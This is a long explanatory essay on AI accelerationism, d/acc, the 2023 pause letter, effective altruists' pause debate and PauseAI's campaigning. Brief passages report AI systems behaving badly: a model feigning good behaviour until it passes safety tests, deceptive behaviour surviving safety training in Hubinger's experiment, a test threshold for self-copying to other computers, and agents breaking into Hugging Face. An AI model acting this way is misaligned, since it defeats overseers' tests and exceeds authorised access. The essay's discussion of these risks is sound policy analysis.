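Much of the essay concerns motives. Andreessen drew an analogy with American Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. He cast people who believe in AI catastrophe as the Baptists, and AI chief executives who would welcome rules that shut out smaller competitors as the bootleggers. He added that anyone who takes a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. The suspicion has some merit, but it applies equally to an investor in AI start-ups who argues against regulating them, and Andreessen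 himself conceded that impugning motives doesn't settle the argument.

Four months later he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints". Its central claim is that everything good follows from growth and that only technology can keep growth going for ever. Andreessen wanted intelligence and energy to feed each other without limit, and a human population of 50 billion or more. He cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that about 98% of the value innovators create goes to the rest of society. He wrote that a 60-year campaign "against technology and against life" had gone under names including "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "existential risk".

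Andreessen used numbers loosely in the manifesto's energy targets. He proposed raising everyone to the American level of energy consumption and then multiplying it by a thousand, with nuclear fission as the clean source. For today's population, that would equal about half the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The waste heat alone would warm the planet by more than 30°C, so most of this growth would have to happen off Earth.

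In the passage most relevant to decelerationism, Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die by preventing an AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder". Oddly, this resembles Peter Singer's drowning child argument, since both men hold that it is wrong to stand by while people die. But anyone who accepts Andreessen's version should also worry about other preventable deaths, including those that GiveWell's charities could avert.

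Andreessen's premise is plausible if AI medicine works, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion, because he counts the people AI would save and leaves out any it might kill. Bostrom weighed the two against each other in his 2026 paper, and Andreessen can skip that step only because he treats the risk as zero. Some kinds of slowdown also wouldn't cause the deaths he had in mind. He mentioned car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and companies could still work on preventing all of these under a ban that covered only superintelligence.

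### Libertarians, nationalists and believers in AI successors

Accelerationists want AI sooner for reasons that sometimes conflict. Many are libertarians who would object to government control of any industry. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes the movement's "radically libertarian slant", though the writer admits to being more moderate in practice. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, calls himself a moderate Democrat and insists that e/acc is nonpartisan. *Effective Accelerationism* (XG, 2023) quotes him with amusement. XG belongs to an older accelerationist movement, many of whose members dismissed e/acc from the start as a centrist version of their idea.

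Nationalists want America to build advanced AI before China does. Andreessen is partly in this camp, and Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes his view that Chinese dominance of AI is the "single greatest risk" the technology poses. This reasoning gives the government a large role in restricting chip exports and guarding the best models from theft. Libertarians who want anyone to be able to download a powerful model have to accept that people in China will download it too. Verdon takes the libertarian side and opposes closing off AI research to compete with foreign rivals, because he thinks openness and variety are America's main advantage over them. Not all China hawks want speed; Steve Bannon, for example, has called for a slower pace.

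Some accelerationists would welcome AI as humanity's successor. The founders wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Verdon counts himself among its "post-humanists", who expect consciousness to need a non-biological body to reach the stars. Some critics took this to mean that he doesn't care whether anyone is conscious. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical post on LessWrong, calls that accusation false but finds a weakness in the founders' assumption that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose to conscious ones in the competition for energy. Nobody knows whether that is true. If it isn't, the competition they want to speed up could fill the universe with unconscious machines.

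Verdon thinks that people will most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological systems. He doesn't look forward to human extinction. Andreessen's view is more human-centered, and he says the machinery of markets and technology may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

### What e/acc shares with longtermism

| | Longtermists who fear AI | Verdon | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
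| What they hope for | Vast numbers of good lives over a very long future | Growing intelligence and energy use, and many more people | Material abundance for 50 billion people or more |
| Chance that AI destroys humanity | High enough to be a priority | Impossible to calculate | A confusion about what AI is |
| Who should steer | Careful developers, governments and treaties | Markets, with open-source models | Markets, in a strong America |
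| Must humans survive? | Most say yes, though some would count good AI lives | Not strictly, but he expects them to | Yes, and AI should serve them |
| What they most want to avoid | Extinction or a permanent dictatorship | Stagnation, or an AI monopoly | Stagnation, or Chinese dominance |

Verdon told Fridman that we have a responsibility to the future people whom a larger civilisation could support. Bostrom's 2003 argument started from the same concern but concluded that safety matters far more than speed. E/acc has no good answer to that argument unless waiting fails to reduce the risk or a delay would never end.

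Verdon argues mainly from the fear that a delay would never end. He describes the alternatives as growing or going back to the forest, and when Fridman asked about a middle course, he replied that the market would supply the caution. Nuclear power is the accelerationists' best evidence. Andreessen recalls that Richard Nixon called for 1,000 reactors by 2000 and that America never built them, and Verdon blames Germany's reactor closures for its dependence on Russian energy. These cases give some reason to expect that emergency rules for AI would outlast the emergency. But they are less persuasive to a longtermist than to anyone else, because losing fifty years of cheap electricity, though serious for the people who live through it, matters very little over a billion years.

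The two sides could also agree about the risk and still disagree about AI successors to humanity. Safety experiments will not resolve that disagreement, because it is about values. Matthew Barnett's utilitarian argument about successors is closer to Verdon's view than to that of most effective altruists.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder whose donation made the Future of Life Institute rich, proposed a compromise in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the "d" stands chiefly for defence but also for decentralisation and democracy. He agreed with accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. He made an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thought could displace humanity as the dominant species, and he put the chance of catastrophe at around 10%.

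Buterin's remedy is to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. For example, vaccines and better indoor air would make pandemics less dangerous, and more secure software would do the same for cyberattacks. A society with strong defences needs less surveillance to stay safe, which addresses Verdon's fear of central control. Buterin acknowledged that effective altruists already called much of this "differential technology development", which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

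In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin considered what to do if defences weren't ready in time. He would first make companies and users legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would give governments a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, using chips that stop working without regular international approval. An e/acc supporter could hardly endorse such a cut. Buterin therefore wants to accelerate most technology but would slow work on superintelligence if the danger became acute.

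Verdon describes d/acc as an attempt at a middle ground between e/acc and effective altruism, and says he encourages such offshoots. In practice, it is difficult to tell defence from attack. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, and which group benefits more may depend on who gets it first.

### Critics of both camps

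The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see the dispute as one within a single movement. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, most of which look forward to a radical transformation of humanity through technology. In a 2024 paper they argued that these ideas overlap, share roots in twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build AGI. In their view, the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both excuse harm that AI companies do now, such as exploiting low-paid workers and taking artists' work without consent. Torres also includes e/acc in this group. Gebru and Torres want developers to give up on AGI and build systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test properly.

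The thesis has a real historical basis. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association before becoming known for his work on existential risk, and the name of Verdon's company recalls extropianism, a 1980s and 1990s movement that sought to overcome ageing and other human limits. But Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, objected that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing on a transhumanist institute's blog, likened the thesis to a conspiracy theory.

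The thesis explains why Verdon and Bostrom can sound alike about expanding into space. It is a poor guide to what people in the "bundle" want, since some support a pause in AI development and others oppose it. It also wouldn't predict that pledgers in effective altruism give most to global health. An argument's origins cannot show that it is false. Gebru and Torres's demand for testable systems is stronger, and it does not depend on their account of where these ideas came from.

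In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, the technology writer Molly White sees inflated egos and greed beneath both effective altruism and e/acc. That may fit some of the billionaires involved, but it hardly describes a nurse who gives a tenth of her pay to buy bednets.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the shared premise for a different reason. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier described AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, and expected its effects to arrive over decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the three call AI transformative and expect rapid improvement to continue, but argue that its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, rather than defend the status quo or plan around superintelligence.

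If they are right, accelerationists and advocates of a pause both care too much about when the next model arrives. A hospital that takes five years to change its procedures gains little from getting the software six months sooner. The argument is less reassuring about accidents and attacks, which can happen before hospitals or anyone else adopts the technology, as when agents broke into Hugging Face.

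### The movement by 2026

E/acc has never had a formal organisation, so nobody knows how many supporters it has. Its demands still won support in Washington. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism, and other technology executives looked forward to lighter regulation. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which Verdon had attacked as a threat to open-source developers.

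The investors with the most power now work through ordinary politics. Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political campaign group that opposes strict AI laws, and David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, attacked effective altruism from inside the government. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast conversation about the essay. These investors' immediate aims are more modest than Verdon's, because fewer rules and a rising share price can satisfy an investor even if consciousness never spreads beyond the solar system.

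## The 2023 pause letter and the debate among effective altruists

In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked AI developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which came out seven months before Marc Andreessen's manifesto. Effective altruists debated pausing AI that September. All the participants thought AI could be dangerous, but none argued for the pause the letter proposed.

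### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every leading developer. It wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and legal liability for harm from AI.

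Companies could keep selling the models they already had, and most AI research could continue. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested judging a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. It cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California.

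The institute's reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of human control over civilisation. The letter's footnotes cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on the harms of language models that Timnit Gebru co-wrote. Gebru nevertheless called the letter sensationalist and objected that it amplified a science-fiction scenario instead of the problems AI already causes.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the letter's release, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI. The Future of Life Institute's website now shows 31,810. Most of the prominent signatories were academics, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the text, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A few, including Jaan Tallinn and Nate Soares of MIRI, had close ties to effective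 altruists or rationalists. Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

No company paused. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might have had very little effect on his company.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, had not expected an immediate pause either. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI should slow down, without being called Luddites. He did well by that measure. In *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Axios judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, because the debate had deepened public unease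 about AI.

In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), the institute pointed to congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the same document that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn some political attention anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the letter added.

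### Why early signatories signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, mainly to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to others connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month halt when they signed. Many sympathised with the idea, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Others thought a halt was unrealistic or the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

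They signed anyway because they wanted to send a message. Reiner thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, who studies robot ethics, wanted regulators to act. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

A large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter warned about. They worried more about false information, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Some thought AI companies were bad at engineering. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build bridges wouldn't just build one and let the public try it. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance of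 it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec approached took part, and those with doubts about the letter may have been especially keen to explain themselves, so the interviews can't establish what share of all signatories feared extinction. They do show that signing the letter is poor evidence of that fear, and even weaker evidence of longtermism. Everyone who responded thought AI was developing too fast, but the technology executive Alessandro Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work.

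### The proposals in the September debate

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised the debate on the EA Forum. In his announcement, *Debate series* (2023), he wrote that the letter seemed unlikely to bring about a pause but had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. Scott Alexander, a widely read rationalist blogger, summarised the results in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter, which they had treated as a compromise between positions they actually held. Most people also thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs, in which case the pause would stop nothing.

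The participants' own proposals differed mainly in what would start a halt and what would end it:

| Proposal | When it starts | When it ends | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter's pause | At once | After six months or more | All leading developers, or governments |
| A halt until regulation is ready | As soon as governments can arrange it | When an agency can vet new models | Governments |
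| A total stop | At once | No fixed date, possibly decades later | Nearly all governments |
| A halt at a trigger | When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities | When its developer shows that the danger is under control | Governments, or the leading company alone |
| Company commitments | When a company's safeguards fall behind its models | When the safeguards catch up | Each company |

David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted a regulator that would approve small or familiar systems quickly and examine the most advanced ones closely. Rob Bensinger of MIRI supported a stop that might last decades. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with Manheim that a pause should be based on an agreement among many countries and international companies.

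An anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for a trigger that would require a developer to stop, for example once its model could do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself to other computers, with 80% reliability. Almost anyone can support the principle that people should not build a very dangerous system, and a trigger doesn't require anyone to give up what they are already doing. But it works only if the tests detect the danger, and Bensinger's side feared that a deceptive system could behave well until it had passed the tests.

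Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* argued for responsible scaling policies, under which a company's own rules determine when it must pause. A related plan, *Coordinated Pausing*, published by GovAI, would make such a promise easier to keep. When one developer's model failed a test, its competitors would be told and would pause related work too, so stopping would not let them take the lead. Since OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their promises in 2025 and 2026, citing competitors, a pause requirement would probably have to be law to bind companies in a close race.

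### The surge when a halt ends

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the most detailed case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She feared, among other things, that AI's abilities would jump suddenly when the pause ended. Chipmakers would keep improving their chips during the pause because gamers and scientists use them too. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, making it 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times as great after twenty. Developers could put all the added computing power into new models as soon as the pause ended.

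Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such jumps. When progress is gradual, researchers can study each system and use it to help make the next one safe. After a jump, they might face a system far more capable than anything they had tested.

At her rate, however, chips improve by only about 15% in six months, so the danger from better chips is small for the letter's pause but serious for a ten-year halt. A jump would also be unlikely to take AI much further than it would have got without the halt. The world would therefore still have gained time, though it would have lost experience with the systems in between.

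Governments could reduce the surge by restricting chip production as well, as Karnofsky's ideal pause would, or by lifting the halt in stages. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage a careful schedule. She pointed out that even if they did, the computing power legally available for training would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a halt.

Better methods are harder to restrict than chips. By one estimate, the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. If language models improved at the same rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would need a sixteenth of the original computation after three years. A legal limit on the size of training runs would have to keep falling to have the same effect. Alexander expected that people would eventually be able to train dangerous systems on a laptop, and that governments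 would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up.

### Less careful developers taking the lead

A pause that covers only some developers gives the others time to catch up. The companies and countries most worried about safety are the most likely to comply, so less careful developers might end up leading AI development. Belrose expected the researchers who cared least about safety to take remote jobs with companies abroad. Illegal laboratories in countries that had paused could rent computers in countries that hadn't.

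The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Tegmark also thought the fear of China was exaggerated. He told Albergotti that China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had, because the Communist Party feared that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. He proposed that governments first control their own companies and then negotiate. Few companies make the chips, and the largest data centres are visible from space, so inspectors would have manufacturers and sites to check.

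The debaters disagreed about whether history showed that a pause was possible. Gerald Monroe, commenting on Belrose's essay, thought it was impossible because many countries had built nuclear weapons despite the danger. Manheim replied that arms treaties had kept the number lower than it would otherwise have been, and that bans on human cloning and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer had succeeded. Belrose thought such comparisons were too hopeful, because advanced AI would be far more useful than anything governments had agreed to give up. Manheim later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued, but not that it was close to impossible.

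Belrose's objection is a strong argument against one country pausing for years, but a much weaker one against a treaty with inspections. A country that is ahead could also pause for less time than its lead. In Alexander's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West can pause for just under two years and still finish first. But it is hard to know how large a lead is.

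Short pauses would largely avoid both the surge and the loss of the lead, but they would leave little time for safety research. A pause lasting decades would allow plenty of time, but only if nearly every country able to build advanced AI took part and governments also restricted chips and methods.

### Safety research without stronger models

Belrose also thought a halt would damage the research it was supposed to help. Researchers learn by trying a method, seeing how a model responds and correcting their mistakes. During a halt they could test ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought companies could already align fairly well. She regarded the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as an earlier pause, because alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. She argued that much of their theoretical work from those years had proved useless or misleading.

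Her comparison exaggerates what researchers would have lost in a pause, because they already had GPT-4 in 2023 and would have kept it. Karnofsky thought they could learn "a huge amount" by studying existing models. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, also defended some of the earlier theory, including parts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But the objection has some merit for a longer pause, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems.

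Belrose was optimistic about alignment partly because developers can inspect and adjust every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do in a brain. She expected ordinary training to weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help a model earn good ratings. Several critics replied that good behaviour in training might only mean that a model had learned to please people who had power over it. Evan Hubinger's experiment at Anthropic, published four months later, partly supports the critics, because deceptive behaviour survived safety training, but Hubinger had deliberately trained it in. The experiment also supports Belrose's claim that researchers need capable models.

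Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. Optimists about alignment opposed a pause, and he thought most pessimists would accept good evidence that a particular system was safe. The anonymous researcher thought optimism shouldn't matter much because, as in Bostrom's arithmetic, the decision depends on whether a pause would improve the outcome.

### Choosing the moment

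If the world is likely to accept only one pause, its timing matters. Supporters of a trigger wanted to wait until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most capable models to study. They also expected clearer evidence of danger to make people willing to stop for longer. Karnofsky worried that if governments paused too soon and nothing bad happened, people would decide the advocates had "cried wolf". Bostrom's 2026 advice to move quickly towards AGI and pause before releasing it follows similar reasoning.

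A late pause is risky because nobody knows where the danger begins. Tegmark compared AI companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff in thick fog. Manheim also pointed out that arms-control talks between two countries can take several years and climate treaties a decade or more, so diplomats who waited for clear evidence might start too late. One answer is to negotiate early and agree on what would trigger a later pause, which requires less confidence about when the danger will begin.

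The fear of using up the only chance to pause applies more to an actual halt than to a call for one. The 2023 letter failed, but more than 134,000 people have since signed the institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence, about four times as many as signed the letter. Governments can also pause more than once, as they would under Karnofsky's ideal plan.

### A halt that never ends

Matthew Barnett feared the opposite, that a temporary halt would become permanent. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

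He cites historical examples on both sides. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. But a 1958 pause in above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty ban five years later, and Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a plan to close every reactor.

Barnett's best argument is that a halt could be hard to end. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system isn't hiding its intentions. If developers had to prove their systems safe, he doubted they could do it within decades, let alone six months. The letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt is open to this problem. The longer a halt lasted, the more governments would also fear the surge at the end, which would give them another reason to extend it.

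Barnett thought that only a worldwide police state could sustain a halt for more than a few decades, because training advanced AI would become so cheap. Alexander considered the fear of a world dictatorship silly. He said that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops. But he also noted that California had come close to banning new housing without a police state. The anonymous researcher replied to Barnett that governments could ban AI research and better chips, which seemed much easier than monitoring everyone.

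Some objections to a pause conflict with each other. If a pause is so poorly enforced that careless developers take the lead, it is unlikely to stop AI for ever. Belrose recognised this and made the two arguments separately. She thought that a worldwide pause was unlikely, and that the kind of government needed to enforce one would carry an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

For a longtermist, a delay of ten or twenty years matters little if it makes AI safer, so Barnett's forecast is alarming only if such a delay would probably become permanent or do lasting damage to politics. Alexander was uneasy about a permanent halt for another reason. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought a world without AI was more likely than not to face ruin or severe decline within a century, most likely through engineered diseases. He still thought short, carefully designed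 pauses could help a great deal.

### Polls on the pace of AI

The debate shows which arguments effective altruists found important, but not how many wanted a pause. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists 263 points for Holly Elmore's essay in favour of taking the case for a pause to the public, and 141 for Belrose's essay against a pause. However, readers also give points to work they find useful but disagree with.

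Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, asked the question more directly. He had noticed that people at each extreme accused effective altruists of being at the other. He asked forum users to place themselves on a scale of 21 policies, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. On this main question, 39 people voted:

| Position | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
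| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate AI in a safer American laboratory | 5% | 2 |

(The vote counts are worked out from the percentages, which add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Of the 39 voters, 23 favoured stopping AI now, later or for good, and only two wanted to speed it up. The poll is weak evidence about the movement because voters were self-selected. People with strong opinions about a pause had the most reason to vote, and someone who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities but rarely reads the forum would probably never have seen the poll. Even a random sample of 39 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points on the 38% who wanted an immediate pause or no AGI at all.

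The scale was also awkward, since each voter had to choose a single point on it. One voter chose moderate regulation, then noticed several conditional pauses further along the scale that he would also support. Denkenberger himself warned of a large bias in the sample. Assuming that AI carried a 10% existential risk now and other dangers added 0.1% a year, he would favour a ten-year delay only if it brought the risk from AI below 9%.

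A second question, about personal conduct, drew 27 votes. Roughly 70% of voters thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those accepted work on making AI more capable. About a quarter thought it wrong to invest in AI. Effective altruists who want governments to slow AI may therefore find it acceptable for someone to work at an AI company such as Anthropic.

The 2024 EA Survey's results on causes and the published results of the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders don't show how many respondents wanted a delay. The 2023 survey of AI researchers in general found that its 2,778 respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

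*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* (2025) was a similar poll of rationalists, held on LessWrong in August 2025, in which about 30 people voted on each policy separately. This avoided the problem of choosing a single point, though the voters were again self-selected. A worldwide pause starting now received the strongest support, while a pause by one country received almost none. Most voters strongly opposed never building AGI.

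## PauseAI and MIRI: campaigners who broke with the mainstream of effective altruism

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht to campaign publicly for a pause. Only a handful of people came to its first protest. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, two of its best-known organisers came from effective altruism. Joseph Miller leads the British branch, and Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Elmore has since left effective altruism and become one of its harshest critics.

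MIRI, the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, spent most of two decades on alignment research before deciding that the work was going too slowly. It now campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence.

### A movement with one demand

PauseAI wants developers to stop building the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards exist. The international organisation, PauseAI Global (2026), says in its charter that it does not oppose technology or want a permanent halt.

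PauseAI's leaders think politicians lack a political incentive to act, rather than an argument for acting. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe a hypothetical politician who hears an expert briefing, believes it and does nothing, because no voter has raised the subject with her. In Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore tries to organise voters, and leaves most of the policy design to groups such as MIRI and ControlAI. Da Rui and Fournes would switch to a better remedy than a pause if one appeared, but they think a movement needs a single clear demand.

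Much of the work is ordinary lobbying. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. *One Year of PauseAI UK* describes how the British chapter proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches.

The protests are still small. About 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports about 1,000 at a PauseAI rally on 21 November. Interest has grown faster than turnout. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of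 the decade.

A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other harms from AI. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who joined the London march because of present-day harms decided on their own, at the assembly afterwards, to support a pause. An attendee replied that nobody seemed to have changed their mind and that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand. The attendee was also troubled that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction.

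### PauseCon 2026

PauseAI trains its organisers at a conference called PauseCon. About 80 people from 15 countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026. PauseAI US ran a separate PauseCon in Washington, where staff taught volunteers to lobby, arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 of them and held a protest at the Capitol. The volunteers asked for a treaty to halt frontier AI and for public statements about the risk of extinction. A milder option was to ask for support for a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal on evaluating advanced AI.

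A MIRI employee who attended in a personal capacity had seen the arguments online and expected to disagree with much more than he did. The trainers told volunteers to obey the law, avoid violence and state their fears frankly. He left wanting more of this work, though he found it hard to judge whether the meetings had changed any minds.

One of his readers objected to PauseAI US's position that it "cautiously" supports some technical safety research. The reader thought AGI was coming and that only an international agreement could prevent it. Individual researchers who avoided work that might advance AI could at best slow it down, so the reader wanted them to concentrate on alignment. The MIRI employee thought alignment research was even less likely to succeed than trying to stop AI. He answered that AI's abilities were so far ahead of alignment that much more research would probably still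 not catch up in time.

### Money for campaigns and money for research

PauseAI US put its yearly budget at about $440,000, for a staff of three, and aimed to raise $1 million for 2026. The international organisation had spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work in August 2026, about 800 times PauseAI US's yearly budget. It also gave $50 million over two years to Kairos, which helps people get into AI safety work.

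Protests need no computing power and volunteers are unpaid, so there is little reason to expect equal funding. But even Da Rui and Fournes's most ambitious plan, which includes paid advertising and staff in several capitals, would cost $3.5 million a year, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

Most of the money for pause groups comes from elsewhere. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) identifies the Future of Life Institute as the largest funder. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant, nearly half of a year's budget. Elmore also names Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among her backers. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and can pay its own staff.

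### Holly Elmore's charge

Elmore organised effective altruists at Harvard for years and then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. She writes that she lost that job because she campaigned for a pause, and eventually also lost a community that had been like an extended family.

Her main charge is that effective altruists dismiss a pause because supporting one would damage their ties to AI companies. Many of them work at these companies or would like to, and technical researchers want access to the models. She also complains that they stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason not to take protest seriously. In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) declined to explore a pause. Her gravest allegation is that its staff gave her false reasons for this because they were serving Anthropic's interests.

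Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky's wife had helped to found it, but these ties don't establish a motive. Karnofsky also published other reasons that year for being wary of a partial pause. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, yet his fund supports Elmore, so a stake in the company evidently doesn't determine whom a donor will fund. Elmore's point about jobs is more persuasive. Whatever they think of a pause, young researchers who hope to work at Anthropic have a reason to avoid people who call such work evil.

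Ordinary effective altruists were friendlier to PauseAI US than Elmore's account might suggest. The group ranked well in the EA Forum's 2024 vote on where to donate, though it narrowly missed the prize money. Elmore accepts that younger and less involved members like the idea of a pause, and directs her criticism at the core of full-time AI safety workers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Objections to the policy and the protests

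*What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024) drew a long argument on the EA Forum. Marcus Abramovitch thought a pause was the wrong policy because safety tests or a register of advanced chips would also slow AI down and have other benefits. Greg Colbourn replied that tests achieve little unless someone has to stop when a model fails.

Abramovitch also described the protests as juvenile and said protesters had called company heads evil. When others asked for evidence, he shared a video of protesters chanting that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were "reckless". He conceded he might have misremembered. Ben West, who had organised the 2023 debate on a pause, found the chant fairly tame.

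Another critic, Matrice Jacobine, worried about PauseAI's allies, such as artists who want to restrict image generators. These artists have good reasons of their own, but their victory would not make anyone safer from superintelligence. Strict copyright rules could even strengthen the largest companies, which can afford licences that small research groups cannot.

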